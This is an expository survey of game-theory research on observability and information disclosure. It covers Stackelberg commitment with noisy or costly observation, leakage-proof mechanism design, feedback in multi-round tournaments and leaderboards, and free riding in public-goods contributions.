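Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested these predictions at Humboldt University in Berlin. Their payoffs differed from those above but led to the same equilibrium formulas. In the noisy treatments, the leader put his choice in an envelope, and a chip drawn from an urn of 100 determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the wrong one on the outside. Subjects kept the same role throughout and never met the same opponent twice.

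| Accuracy of report | Leaders | Rounds | Leaders playing S, first round | Leaders playing S, last round | Both playing S, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 5 | 75% | 70% | 69% |
| 99% | 20 | 5 | 65% | 95% | 74% |
| 90% | 20 | 5 | 35% | 70% | 47% |
| 90% | 11 | 10 | 27% | 82% | 61% |

When the report was 90% accurate, many leaders avoided S at first but chose it more often as they gained experience. By the last round, S was more common with 99% accuracy than with perfect observation. Huck and Müller suspect that the subjects with perfect observation had become bored and were trying something different.

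Leaders learned to play S because followers trusted the reports. Followers played C after only about 8% of the reports of S, whereas in Bagwell's equilibrium they always play C.

The followers did not quite fit the mixed equilibrium either. Huck and Müller could not reject it for the last rounds, but few followers received a report of C in those rounds. Most followers believed the reports they received. Over all rounds of the noisy treatments, followers answered a report of C with S in only 14 of 102 cases (14%), whereas the mixed equilibrium predicts 49% when the report is 99% accurate and 37.5% when it is 90% accurate.

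Even if the leader always played S in the first game above, a follower who believed a 99% accurate report would lose only 0.01 per game compared with one who ignored it. If the follower thinks he plays C more than 1% of the time, she does better to believe the report, because a report of C is then more likely to be true than false.

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer criticise Bagwell's result by arguing that a follower is almost never completely sure what a leader has done, since she may be unsure of his preferences, beliefs or rationality. A report of his move is then useful to her, and he has a reason to influence it. They cite Maggi (1999), who showed that commitment can survive noise even without randomised strategies if the leader has private information, such as a firm's own costs.

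Mistakes by the leader can have the same effect. Suppose he takes the action he did not intend 2% of the time. Whichever action he intends, a 99% accurate report is then more likely to be right than wrong, so she believes it. He therefore does better by intending S, and the hidden outcome is no longer an equilibrium.

### What happens if players learn slowly

The learning models in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example* (Oechssler and Schlag, 1997) support the opposite conclusion. In these models, a population of leaders and a population of followers meet repeatedly and gradually adopt strategies that do well.

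Suppose all leaders play S and all followers believe the reports. A follower who always plays S does slightly better, because errors never mislead her, so this strategy spreads. Once about half the followers use it, leaders do better by playing C. In the replicator dynamic, a standard model of this process, strategies grow according to how much better than average they do. Play that starts near the mixed equilibrium keeps circling it, while play that starts near the hidden outcome moves towards it. The set of starting points that lead to the hidden outcome does not shrink to nothing as the noise goes to zero.

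Oechssler and Schlag also studied finite populations in which players imitate success or choose best responses, and rarely switch strategy at random. If each population has more than $1/\varepsilon$ members (100 when the report is 99% accurate), play is almost always at the hidden outcome in the long run. One random switch can start play moving away from any other resting point, but leaving the hidden outcome takes at least two.

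Only one of the processes Oechssler and Schlag studied favours the visible outcome when the noise is small. In that process, players who revise their strategy choose a best response to the exact mix of strategies in the other population. Oechssler and Schlag consider it somewhat unrealistic for players to know this much.

The experiment cannot show which view is right about the long run, because a disadvantage of 0.01 per game is too small to change anyone's habits in ten rounds. But the long-run result for finite populations assumes that random switches are extremely rare. If leaders do something unexpected more often than reports are wrong, followers gain by believing the reports. A designer who publishes moves with a low error rate can therefore expect the visible outcome, at least among people who have not played the game many times.

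### When looking costs something

Várdy (2004), in *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, studied games in which the follower can pay a small amount to see the leader's move exactly and otherwise sees nothing. In a pure-strategy equilibrium, the follower never pays, because she already knows what the leader did. The leader knows that she won't look, so the outcome is the same as if his move were hidden.

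Randomising can again restore the leader's advantage. If looking costs 0.01 in the game above, he can play C 1% of the time, while she looks half the time and otherwise plays S without looking. Looking earns her 1 more when he plays C, or 0.01 on average, which equals the cost. He gets 5 from either action, as much as when she can see his move for free.

Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, showed that randomising doesn't help in contests where players can choose any level of effort. The leader can't credibly randomise because his payoff has a single peak, so one effort is strictly best for him whatever he expects the follower to do. The follower can therefore work out his effort without looking, and any cost of looking, however small, leads to the same outcome as if his effort were hidden. They proved the same result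 for contests in which players choose when to act and can see for free whether their rival has acted, but must pay to learn the rival's effort.

With any such cost, total effort in the contest with values of 60 and 40 is 24 whoever leads, rather than 30 when the favourite visibly leads and 20 when the underdog does. If the favourite goes first, an organiser who wants more effort should tell the underdog the favourite's effort directly instead of making her search for it. If the underdog goes first, charging the favourite a small fee to see the underdog's effort raises total effort as much as secrecy would.

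The same applies to the two growers. If the follower has to pay even a cent to see how many crates the leader brings, she doesn't look, both bring 4 crates, and she earns 16 instead of 9. She gains as much from the fee as she would from publicly refusing to look, and she doesn't have to announce anything.

*The Fragility of Commitment* (2013), also by Morgan and Várdy, found that in standard models of both price and quantity competition, a small cost of observing the leader's move leads to the same payoffs as if the move were hidden. But the leader's advantage returned when they replaced fully rational players with players who sometimes make mistakes but choose better actions more often than worse ones. The follower then can't be sure what the leader did, so it is worth paying to find out.

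Luck can also give the follower a reason to look. Morgan and Várdy compared contests, where the follower can pay to see the leader's effort, with tournaments, where she can pay to see his result, which depends on both effort and luck. Even if a long jumper knows exactly how hard a rival tried, she doesn't know how far he jumped, so she will pay a small amount to find out. The leader therefore keeps the whole benefit of moving first. An organiser who wants early moves to influence later ones should publish results rather than hours worked or money spent.

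In the laboratory, a small cost of looking reduces the leader's advantage less than the pure-strategy theory predicts. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer report that in a 2004 experiment by Morgan and Várdy, leaders kept their advantage when the cost was small but lost it when the cost was large.

### When hidden moves leak

Moves that a designer tries to hide can leak. *Mechanism Design with Information Leakage* (Häfner, Pycia and Zeng, 2026) studies a designer who sets the rules of a game but can't control, or even verify, who sees whose moves. Its examples include eavesdroppers who intercept bids in online auctions and traders who see other people's orders on a blockchain before the network has processed them.

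In a first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, a leaked bid can lower the seller's revenue and send the object to the bidder who values it less. Suppose two bidders have independent values, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Without a leak, each bids half their value, and the seller's expected revenue is 1/3. With a leak, the second bidder sees the first one's bid and wins ties, and the first bidder knows this. She matches his bid whenever her value is at least as high. His best bid is still half his value, but now whoever wins pays that amount, so the seller's expected revenue falls to 1/4. The second bidder wins despite valuing the object less a quarter of the time.

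Häfner and colleagues call an equilibrium leakage-proof if, for every pattern of leaks, there is still an equilibrium in which everyone acts as they would have without leaks. They also give a simpler test. An equilibrium is leakage-proof if each player would still want to keep to the original plan when able to see everything the others do at the same moment, now and at every later stage. The first-price auction in the example above fails this test, because a bidder who planned to bid 0.4 and sees a rival bid of 0.3 would rather bid just over 0.3.

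In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is therefore a best response to any rival bid, whether or not the bidder has seen it.

In a Dutch auction, the price falls until someone accepts it. Without leaks, this is strategically the same as a first-price auction, because each bidder in effect chooses the price at which to stop it. To make the auction leakage-proof, the auctioneer can ask one bidder at a time, in a fixed order at each price, whether they accept. Bidders then never act simultaneously, and because the auction ends when someone accepts, all they learn about their rivals while it runs is that nobody has accepted yet. This protects bidders' actions but not their intentions, so if a bidder gives a broker instructions in advance, someone could still leak them.

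Häfner and colleagues proved that leakage-proofness is, in a sense, necessary as well as sufficient. If a game can give players the same expected payoffs under every pattern of leaks, then once the designer removes moves that nobody makes in equilibrium, the game must have a leakage-proof equilibrium with those payoffs. To prove this, they consider leaks that are very rare but reveal everything to one player. Because the leaks are so rare, the other players behave almost as if they never happened. If the leaked information were useful, the player who received it would earn more than the intended payoff, which contradicts the assumption that leaks don't affect payoffs.

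A seller with one object can protect against leaks without losing expected revenue when the bidders' values are independent and private. A well-designed Dutch auction earns as much on average as the best auction without leaks. If the values also come from the same distribution and it satisfies a standard regularity condition, a second-price auction with the right minimum price does equally well. In the example with values between 0 and 1, this minimum is 1/2 and the expected revenue is 5/12.

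With several objects, the seller may have to give up some revenue to make an auction leakage-proof. In one example with two bidders and two identical units that must both be sold, the best auction without leaks earns 191/45, or about 4.244. A leakage-proof auction can earn the same by asking the bidders four yes-or-no questions in public, one at a time. If each bidder had to have a plan that was best whatever the others did, as in a second-price auction, revenue would be at most 38/9, or about 4.222. But Häfner and colleagues note that with more bidders, units or possible values, leakage-proof auctions can earn less than the best auction without leaks.

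Games in which players need to be unpredictable are especially vulnerable to leaks. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. In equilibrium, both choose at random. A player who sees the other's choice before choosing wins every time, so the equilibrium isn't leakage-proof, even though neither player has any private facts. The secret recommendations and secret order of moves in the previous section carry a similar risk, because they work only while players are uncertain about what others have done.

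A mistaken fear of leaks can raise a seller's revenue. Häfner and colleagues describe a first-price auction in which each of two bidders wrongly believes the other will see their bid. Both bid more than usual, and the seller earns more than any auction could if the bidders' beliefs were correct. A seller can't rely on this, because when bidders correctly judge how often leaks occur, the losses from leaks are at least as large as the gains from higher bids.

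### What a designer can rely on

Wrong reports are a bigger problem than missing ones for a designer who wants followers to respond to a move. Suppose the report in Bagwell's game is never wrong but reaches the follower only with probability $r$. If she plays S whenever she hears nothing, the leader gets 5 from S and $4r+6(1-r)$ from C, so he plays S as long as $r$ is at least 1/2. He therefore keeps his full advantage even if the report goes missing 40% of the time. In pure strategies, he loses that advantage if the report always arrives but is wrong 1% of the time.

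The threshold depends on the payoffs. In Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's example, the leader takes the action it would choose if its move were hidden when the chance of being seen is below 2/3, randomises when the chance is between 2/3 and 3/4, and takes the action it would choose if its move were visible when the chance is above 3/4. They report that leaders in experiments by Güth, Müller and Spiegel (2006) and by Fischer and colleagues (2006) gained more as this chance rose, roughly as the theory predicts.

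Some errors are harmless if they occur in only one direction. Suppose the report always records S correctly but shows S 1% of the time when the leader played C. A report of C proves that the leader played C, so the follower answers it with C. The leader gets 5 from S and only 4.02 from C, so he plays S. If the report instead sometimes showed C when he had played S, the follower could again dismiss a report of C as an error. A designer who wants to encourage an action should therefore make sure the record never misses it, for example by giving the leader a receipt to show.

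Hiding a move is less sensitive to small failures than showing one. If the second grower sees the first one's crates with probability $r$ and otherwise has to guess, the first grower brings $12/(3-r)$ crates. A 10% chance of a leak raises his crates from 4 to 4.14 and total output from 8 to 8.07. In Bagwell's game, the outcome is the same as with a fully hidden move as long as the chance of a leak is below one half.

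Unreliable rumours should do even less harm, because the hidden outcome remains an equilibrium in Bagwell's game as long as the rumours are sometimes wrong, however rarely. Huck and Müller's results suggest that a designer should not count on this when rumours are 90% accurate, because people believe them. But if rumours are wrong more than a quarter of the time, the leader prefers C even when the follower believes everything she hears. A designer who can't stop leaks might therefore try to make them less reliable.

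A leader may also not know whether the follower sees his move, or whether she thinks he knows that she does. According to Häfner and colleagues, Penta and Zuazo-Garin (2022) identified the predictions that hold whatever players believe about who observes whom, provided that they are rational and commonly believe one another to be. Such doubts matter less when being seen doesn't change the leader's best choice, as in a Tullock contest between two equal players.

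If leaks are frequent and accurate, the designer may have to restrict the moves themselves. A growers' association that wants each grower to bring 4 crates can set a limit of 4. The first grower then can't bring more, and bringing fewer would only lower his profit. The second grower also brings 4, whether or not she sees his move. The association has to know the right limit and be able to enforce it, which wouldn't be necessary if it could keep the first move secret.

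## Tournaments with several rounds: whether to reveal who is ahead

Many contests continue after the first results are in. Employees compete for a promotion over several years, with a review after each one, and teams in a prediction contest keep improving their entries until the deadline. Unlike contestants who arrive one after another and choose their effort once, these players can respond to an interim result by working harder or giving up. The result doesn't show exactly how hard anyone has worked, because it depends partly on luck or ability.

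### Close races and wide gaps

In *Information Feedback in a Dynamic Tournament*, Aoyagi (2010) studied two equal players who compete over two rounds. In each round, a player's score is the sum of effort and luck, and the player with the higher total score wins a prize worth 1. Only the organiser sees the gap between the scores after the first round. The disclosure rule can reveal all, part or none of this gap.

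Suppose the players learn that the gap is $x$. Extra effort changes the outcome only if luck in the second round almost exactly cancels the gap. Let $\varphi(x)$ be the probability density of the difference in second-round luck at $x$. When both players exert the same effort, a little more raises either player's chance of winning at the rate $\varphi(x)$. If $c(a)$ is the cost of second-round effort $a$, each player chooses the effort at which

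$$c'(a)=\varphi(x).$$

The player ahead and the player behind therefore work equally hard, whatever the gap.

For example, suppose the difference in the players' luck in each round is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. An extra point of effort in the second round raises a player's chance of winning by 4.0 percentage points if the scores are level, 2.4 if the gap is 10 points and 0.5 if it is 20. Players who don't know the gap average over all the possibilities, which gives 2.8. Revealing the gap therefore raises second-round effort if the gap is below about 8.3 points, which happens 60% of the time, and lowers effort otherwise.

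This pattern depends on small differences in luck being the most likely. Aoyagi points out that if the distribution of these differences has one peak on each side of zero, players may work hardest when one of them is some way ahead.

### Aoyagi's condition on marginal cost

Whether revealing the gap raises effort on average depends on how the players' marginal cost rises. Suppose the organiser makes an announcement $y$, which may be exact or vague. The players then choose an effort $a(y)$ that satisfies $c'(a(y))=\mathbb{E}[\varphi(x)\mid y]$. Averaging over all possible announcements gives

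$$\mathbb{E}[c'(a(y))]=\mathbb{E}[\varphi(x)]=c'(a^N),$$

where $a^N$ is effort without feedback. So the average marginal cost is the same under every disclosure rule. If $c'$ is convex, its average over varying efforts is at least its value at the average effort (Jensen's inequality), so average effort can't exceed $a^N$. The organiser then does best by revealing nothing. If $c'$ is concave, the inequality reverses and the organiser does best by revealing the exact gap. If $c'$ is linear, as it is when cost is quadratic, the rule makes no difference.

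Suppose the race is equally likely to be close or lopsided. An extra unit of effort is worth 16 to a player in a close race and 4 in a lopsided one, so it is worth 10 on average to a player who doesn't know which kind of race it is.

| Marginal cost | Effort if close | Effort if lopsided | Average with feedback | Effort without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a^2$ (convex) | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.16 |
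| $a$ (linear) | 16 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| $\sqrt a$ (concave) | 256 | 16 | 136 | 100 |

In all three rows, each unit of effort costs more than the last. The organiser has to know whether marginal cost rises faster or slower as effort increases, which depends on the sign of the cost function's third derivative. Aoyagi notes that economists do not generally agree on the sign of such derivatives. If contestants are already working nearly as many hours as they can, marginal cost probably rises faster and faster, which would favour hiding the gap.

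Equal players put in the same first-round effort under every disclosure rule. When the lead is visible, a player's extra first-round effort widens the gap if that player turns out to be ahead, so the rival eases off, but narrows it if the player turns out to be behind, so the rival works harder. Between equal players, these two effects cancel.

Aoyagi's theorem covers equilibria in which both players exert the same first-round effort, and it requires luck to matter enough for such an equilibrium to exist. The curvature condition has to hold only for efforts that could arise in the second round. The result extends to unequal first-round efforts if the organiser has a strong enough preference for effort to be balanced between the two players.

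Partial disclosure can help when the marginal cost of effort is convex at low effort and concave at high effort. Aoyagi shows that the organiser can then do better than full disclosure by revealing the exact gap when it is small and revealing only that it is large otherwise. This works because variation in effort raises the average in close races, where effort is high, and reduces it in lopsided races, where effort is low.

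The organiser may also be able to choose the date of the report, the prizes and the weight of each round. According to *When to Release Feedback in a Dynamic Tournament*, the date affects how much a report raises or lowers total effort, but not whether it raises or lowers it. The effect is largest at some point after halfway. In *Optimal Effort Incentives in Dynamic Tournaments*, Klein and Schmutzler let the organiser set prizes and weights as well, and found that the decision to reveal performance still depends only on the cost of effort.

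An organiser who wasn't bound by the announced rule would always say the race was close, so the players would ignore the announcement and the outcome would be the same as with no feedback. Ederer (2010), in *Feedback and Motivation in Dynamic Tournaments*, considered an organiser who can stay silent but can't lie. Players would take silence as a sign of a wide gap, so the organiser would reveal any gap smaller than the one they suspected, and in the end would reveal every gap. Aoyagi suggests leaving evaluation to a personnel department that has nothing to gain from the players' effort.

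### When players learn how able they are

Ederer mainly changes this model by assuming that nobody knows the players' abilities at the start. If ability adds points to a player's score, Aoyagi's condition still determines whether feedback raises effort. But effort responds more strongly to a reported gap, because a player who is behind on points is probably also less able.

The advice can change if ability makes effort more productive. Suppose output is ability times effort plus luck, and effort has a quadratic cost. Ederer first assumes that luck is uniformly distributed, so the gap itself doesn't affect the value of extra effort. Each player then chooses an effort proportional to their expected ability. Without feedback, two players with an expected ability of 1 might each exert an effort of 1, for a combined expected output of 2. If a report raises one player's expected ability to 1.2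 and lowers the other's to 0.8, they exert 1.2 and 0.8. Total effort is still 2, but expected output rises to $1.2^2+0.8^2=2.08$, because more of the effort comes from the player who is probably more able.

Feedback also raises first-round effort in this case. A player who does well in the first round makes the rival more pessimistic about their own ability, so the rival works less in the second. Both players work harder in the first round to create this impression, but neither misleads the other in equilibrium because each expects the extra effort. When luck is uniformly distributed, full feedback therefore increases output in both rounds.

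When luck is normally distributed, a wide gap again discourages both players, and either revealing or hiding the gap can be better. Ederer calculated equilibria for players with an expected ability of 1. When the variance of ability was 1, feedback lowered average second-round effort but raised first-round effort and total output. After a gap of 40, the player ahead exerted an effort of about 12 and the player behind about 5. When the variance was 0.5, feedback lowered both total effort and total output. More uncertainty about ability doesn't always favour feedback, though, because the players' second-round efforts can become too unequal.

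An employer would ideally tell employees what they are good at without telling them how far ahead or behind they are. Ederer adds that the two are difficult to separate in practice.

### Revealing only that everyone has failed

Goltsman and Mukherjee (2011), in *Interim Performance Feedback in Multistage Tournaments*, found that the best rule in their model is to disclose the interim results only if all workers have performed poorly. Workers either succeed or fail in each round. A rule that increases effort in the last round may reduce it earlier, so the employer has to consider both effects.

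A small example shows why partial disclosure can be best. Two players compete over two rounds for a prize worth 1, which goes to the player with more successes. A coin toss breaks ties. In each round, each player chooses a probability of success $p$ at a cost of $p^2/2$. Players see results, including their own, only if the employer reveals them. The table shows the two players' combined effort.

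| Report after round one | First-round effort | Expected second-round effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.76 | 0.76 | 1.53 |
| Both results | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1.58 |
| Only whether both failed | 0.87 | 0.75 | 1.62 |
| Only whether both succeeded | 0.73 | 0.77 | 1.49 |

Full disclosure produces the most effort in the second round. Players who know they are level each choose an effort of 0.5. If only one of them has succeeded, the player ahead chooses 0.2 and the player behind chooses 0.4.

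Announcing only that both players have failed makes failure less attractive, because it leads to a second round that demands a lot of effort. Players therefore try harder to succeed in the first round. Announcing only that both have succeeded has the opposite effect, because the demanding second round then follows success. The cost of effort is quadratic here, and with quadratic cost the disclosure rule would make no difference in Aoyagi's model. Aoyagi thinks the contrast probably comes from measuring performance as success or failure rather than as effort plus luck.

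### Contests made up of several battles

In some contests, teams compete in a series of battles, such as districts in an election or matches between clubs. In *Outcome Disclosure and Temporal Refinement in Multi-Battle Team Contests*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked whether players should know who won the earlier battles. Each player fights one battle, and the team that wins most of them gets the prize. All the battles take place, even if one team already has a majority.

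Their example has three battles and a prize worth 1 to every member of the winning team. Team A's player is twice as able as team B's in the first battle, equally able in the second and half as able in the third. In each battle, the player with the higher output wins, and both players bear the cost of their output. Team A wins the three battles with probabilities 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

A player cares about winning a battle only if each team wins one of the other two, so the stakes of a battle equal the probability of that split. If the organiser hides earlier results, the stakes of the three battles are 1/2, 5/8 and 1/2. If the organiser reveals each result, the stakes of the first battle stay at 1/2. The stakes of the second are 3/4 if team A won the first and 1/4 if it lost. The stakes of the third are 1 if the teams have won one battle each and 0 if one team has won both. Disclosure makes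 the stakes of the second and third battles vary, but their averages remain 5/8 and 1/2.

Players' average spending on a battle doubles when its stakes double, so disclosure can't change their expected total spending, which is 1.125 in this example under either rule. But it can change how much output that spending produces. If the cost of output is proportional to its square, expected output in the third battle is the square root of the stakes. This is 0.707 when the stakes are always 1/2, but averages only 0.5 when they are equally likely to be 1 or 0. The table shows expected total output over the three battles.

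| Cost of producing $x$ is proportional to | Earlier results hidden | Only the third pair sees earlier results | Every result revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x^2$ (convex) | 2.468 | 2.261 | 2.240 |
| $x$ (linear) | 1.375 | 1.375 | 1.375 |
| $\sqrt x$ (concave) | 0.510 | 0.635 | 0.667 |

Chen and colleagues prove the same ranking for any odd number of battles, including when players' abilities are private. Hiding the results ranks first when output costs are convex, showing them ranks first when costs are concave, and partial reports fall in between. The organiser can hide the results only if every battle takes place, because if the contest stopped once one team had a majority, players in a late battle would know that neither team had won yet.

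Aoyagi's result and this one both apply Jensen's inequality, but to different curves. In Aoyagi's tournament, players work until their marginal cost equals the value of extra effort, so the curvature of marginal cost matters. In these battles, players' total spending rises in proportion to the stakes, so the curvature of cost itself matters. With a quadratic cost, Aoyagi's organiser is indifferent, while an organiser of these battles should hide the results. With a cost proportional to $x^{1.5}$, cost is convex but marginal cost is concave, so Aoyagi's organiser should reveal the results, while an organiser of these battles should still hide them. An organiser therefore needs to know how effort determines the winner as well as how much it costs.

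### When nobody knows whether someone has succeeded

In a race to innovate, players may not know whether the goal is possible. Hinnosaar cites Halac, Kartik and Liu (2017) on contests in which players learn about this as they compete. News that nobody has succeeded can make everyone give up.

Suppose two firms can each work for two rounds on a discovery, with a prize of 100. The discovery is equally likely to be possible or impossible. If it is possible, a firm has a 2/3 chance of making it in each round it works. Each round of work costs a firm 8, and a firm always knows whether its own work has succeeded.

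If the organiser announces that both firms failed in the first round, the firms conclude that there is only a 10% chance that the discovery is possible. Another round of work is then worth at most 6.7 to either firm, so both stop. If the organiser announces nothing, a firm that has failed doesn't know whether its rival has also failed, and thinks there is a 25% chance that the discovery is possible.

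Hiding the firms' results doesn't help if the first firm to succeed takes the whole prize. In that case, a firm gains from a second attempt only if its rival has also failed, so the attempt is worth at most 5.6. But if all the firms that succeed by the deadline share the prize equally, the attempt is worth 9.3, and a firm that has failed tries again. This raises the probability of a discovery from 44% to 49%. The firms sometimes duplicate each other's work, so this design suits an organiser who values the discovery highly.

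Sharing the prize would not be enough if the organiser still announced the results. The firms would stop working if they heard that both had failed, and a firm that heard its rival had succeeded would keep working on a discovery the organiser already had.

Ely, Georgiadis and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Feedback in Contests*, studied players who work continuously and may not know about even their own successes. Success arrives at a rate of 1 while a player works, only the first success counts, and effort costs $c$ per unit of time. Let $R_t$ be the player's expected reward for succeeding at time $t$. Without any feedback, the player keeps working until the deadline $T$ if, at every moment,

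$$e^{-t}R_t\ \ge\ c+\int_t^T e^{-s}R_s\,ds .$$

The left side is the expected gain from working now, since $e^{-t}$ is the probability that the player has not yet succeeded. The integral is the later rewards that the player gives up by succeeding now.

A constant reward of $R=ce^T$ satisfies this condition exactly at every moment, so the organiser doesn't need to pay more for early success. But the reward must rise quickly as the contest gets longer, from $2.7c$ for a deadline of 1 to $20c$ for a deadline of 3. If players learn of their own success immediately, a constant reward of $c$ is enough, because anyone still working knows they haven't succeeded. But players then stop working once they succeed.

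The best contest that Ely and colleagues found runs in cycles of fixed length. During a cycle, players always know whether they themselves have succeeded but learn nothing about their rivals, so they can't become discouraged by hearing that someone else has already earned a share of the prize. At the end of the cycle, everyone who has succeeded shares the prize equally, regardless of when they did so. If nobody has, the organiser announces this and the contest starts again.

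Some innovations also have milestones along the way. When a rival reaches one, the others are less likely to win but have more reason to think the goal is possible. *Designing Dynamic Contests* shows that the designer can do better by withholding news of partial progress for a while and then releasing it. It also suggests awarding intermediate prizes, since these let other players know that someone has reached a milestone.

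### Evidence from leaderboards

Lemus and Marshall (2021), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, studied 57 contests on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. The average contest had 894 teams and a prize of about $30,000. A public leaderboard showed each entry's score as soon as the entry arrived.

All these contests had a leaderboard, so Lemus and Marshall couldn't compare them with contests that had none. Instead, they used the data to estimate a model in which players decide after each entry whether to make another, and then simulated the contests without the leaderboard. In the simulations, players have to decide when their own score is good enough without knowing their rivals' scores. The simulations imply that the leaderboard increases the number of entries by 21% on average and the best score by 1.7%. Most of the additional entries come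 from stronger players.

The data also suggest that falling behind discourages teams. When a team was one standard deviation further behind the best score, its current entry was 2.8 percentage points more likely to be its last. After a new entry clearly raised the best score, the number of entries fell by about 2% overall, but teams that finished in the top ten submitted about 5% more, while the others submitted about 4% fewer. A sponsor who needs one excellent solution may therefore gain from a leaderboard even if it drives many teams away.

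Lemus and Marshall found that leaderboards increased the number of entries most in contests where each entry took a lot of work relative to the prize, or where strong players' scores varied widely. Players who can't see the scores tend to stop too early when entries take a lot of work. When scores vary widely, the lead changes hands more often, so a team that is behind has more reason to continue.

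They also ran an experiment that didn't depend on their model. They set up 44 Kaggle contests for students at the University of Illinois, identical except that a randomly chosen half had a leaderboard. The leaderboard significantly increased both the number of entries and the best score. The two groups of contests attracted the same number of participants on average, so the difference doesn't seem to come from more people joining.

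Other experiments have found less benefit. Goel and colleagues report that Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha also tested public leaderboards, with results that contrast with Lemus and Marshall's. In Goel and colleagues' own all-pay auctions, described earlier, 180 students at NYU Abu Dhabi each played five games under every disclosure rule. Average total bids exceeded the value of the prize by 8.7% when players learned only who was ahead, and by 7.0% to 7.6% under the other rules. Each figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the experiment can't rule out small differences between the rules.

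The players in these auctions bid money, so each extra unit cost them the same amount. Chen and colleagues also found that disclosure makes no difference to total output in this linear case. Individual players still responded to what they saw. After a visible head start of 30% of the prize, each player should in theory add nothing in the second round 30% of the time. The estimates of Goel and colleagues imply that the player behind did so about 39% of the time and the player ahead only about 13%, so a visible lead discouraged the player behind but didn't make the player ahead relax.

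## Shared projects: free riding on visible contributions

In a shared project, each player's effort helps the others, rather than harming them as it does in a contest. Economists call something a public good if everyone benefits from it whether or not they contributed, as with street lights or free software. This gives people a reason to free ride, or leave others to contribute. Showing early contributions can make this worse, because someone who gives little at the start can count on later contributors to make up the difference.

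### Two neighbours and their street lights

*Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods* (Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues, 2009) describes and tests a model that Varian published in 1994. In the model, two people each decide how much to give, and both benefit from the total, $G$. Suppose they are neighbours paying for street lights, and she values the lights more than he does. Her payoff is $2\ln G$ minus what she gives, and his is $\ln G$ minus what he gives.

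An extra dollar of lighting is worth $2/G$ to her and $1/G$ to him. She therefore wants to add money until the total reaches 2, while he wants to stop at 1. If the designer hides their gifts, she gives 2 and he gives nothing. He can't contribute in equilibrium, because she would always bring the total up to 2, and at that level his last dollar is worth only 50 cents to him.

Now suppose she goes first and he sees her gift. If she gives less than 1, he tops the total up to 1, so her gift costs her money without adding any light. She does best in this range by giving nothing, which earns her $2\ln 1=0$. If she gives more than 1, he adds nothing, and her best choice is 2, which earns her $2\ln 2-2=-0.61$. So she gives nothing, he gives 1, and the total halves.

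| | Gifts hidden | Keener neighbour first, visible | Other neighbour first, visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her gift | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| His gift | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Her payoff | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| His payoff | 0.69 | −1 | 0.69 |
| Combined payoff | 0.08 | −1 | 0.08 |

The payoffs leave out the neighbours' other money, so only the differences between payoffs matter. Of the four cases in the earlier table for two movers, this is the one where the follower's action helps the leader, but the follower does less when the leader does more.

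In Varian's model, showing the first gift never raises the total, and lowers it only if one person is moderately keener than the other. If the lights were worth $a\ln G$ to her, she would earn 0 by free riding and $a\ln a-a$ by paying for all of them herself. Paying earns her more once $a$ exceeds about 2.72, so she then pays whether or not he can see her gift. If the neighbours are equally keen, the total is 1 under both rules, and visibility only lets the first mover leave the second to pay.

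A designer who wants more light should hide the keener neighbour's gift or let the less keen neighbour go first. Auctioning the first turn would also work. Going first instead of second is worth 1.69 to the less keen neighbour and 0.61 to the keener one, so the less keen neighbour wins the auction and gives nothing, and the keener one gives 2.

Even that total is too low. The neighbours' combined payoff is highest at a total of 3, where it is 0.30. The designer can reach that total by disclosing promises instead of gifts. Each neighbour first announces what share of the other's gift they will pay, and then both decide how much to give. She gains from paying part of his gift because each dollar he gives then costs her less than giving a dollar herself. In the only subgame-perfect outcome, she pays two-thirds of every dollar and he pays one-third, which matches what the last dollar is worth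 to each of them.

Visibility can do more damage when there are more givers. Hinnosaar notes that the model of contests with many movers also describes people who divide their money between themselves and a public good. Private consumption plays the role of effort, so the public good is largest when every choice is hidden. Suppose three people have $12 each, and each person's payoff is the money they keep times the total given by all three. If their gifts are hidden, each gives $3, for a total of $9. If each sees the earlier gifts, the first two give nothing and the third gives $6. Payoffs fall from 81 each to 72, 72 and 36, so even the two free riders would prefer secrecy. Hinnosaar cites several earlier models, starting with Fershtman and Nitzan (1991), in which free riding may also get worse when people can adjust their contributions after seeing earlier ones.

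### When a visible contribution brings in more

Charities often announce large early gifts. This would be a mistake if donors behaved like the two neighbours, but some donors give more when others do. Suppose the second neighbour now gives half of what he thinks the first gave, perhaps because he would be embarrassed to give less. If her gift is hidden, she takes his gift as fixed and tops the total up to 2, so she gives 1.33 and he gives 0.67. If he can see her gift, he adds 50 cents for every dollar she gives. She then maximises $2\ln(1.5x)-x$, so she gives 2 and he gives 1, and the total is 3 instead of 2.

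Anwar and Georgalos (2024), in *Position uncertainty in a sequential public goods game*, cite Romano and Yildirim (2001) on when a charity prefers to announce gifts as they arrive. Announcing a gift benefits the charity when later donors respond by giving more. The paper also cites Vesterlund (2003), who showed that announcing gifts can help a worthwhile charity prove its quality to later donors.

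How contributions combine also matters. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes projects that depend on the sum of everyone's efforts, on the lowest effort (the weakest link) or on the highest (the best shot). The street lights depend on the sum. In a best-shot project, a first mover whose choice is visible can do nothing and leave the work to the other player, as the keener neighbour did.

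Disclosure helps in weakest-link projects. Suppose two firms share a computer network that is only as secure as the less protected firm. Each can spend up to 1 on protection and gains 2 for every unit of the lower of the two amounts. If spending is hidden, any equal amounts from 0 to 1 form an equilibrium, so both firms may spend nothing because each expects the other to spend nothing. If the second firm sees what the first one spent, it matches that amount, so the first spends 1.

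### Teams in which shirking spreads

The same reasoning applies to workers whose tasks depend on one another. Winter (2006), in *Co-location and Incentives*, studied a manager who can't see how hard anyone works and can pay a bonus only if the whole project succeeds. The manager wants to get everyone to work at the lowest total cost, and can choose whether workers see one another's effort.

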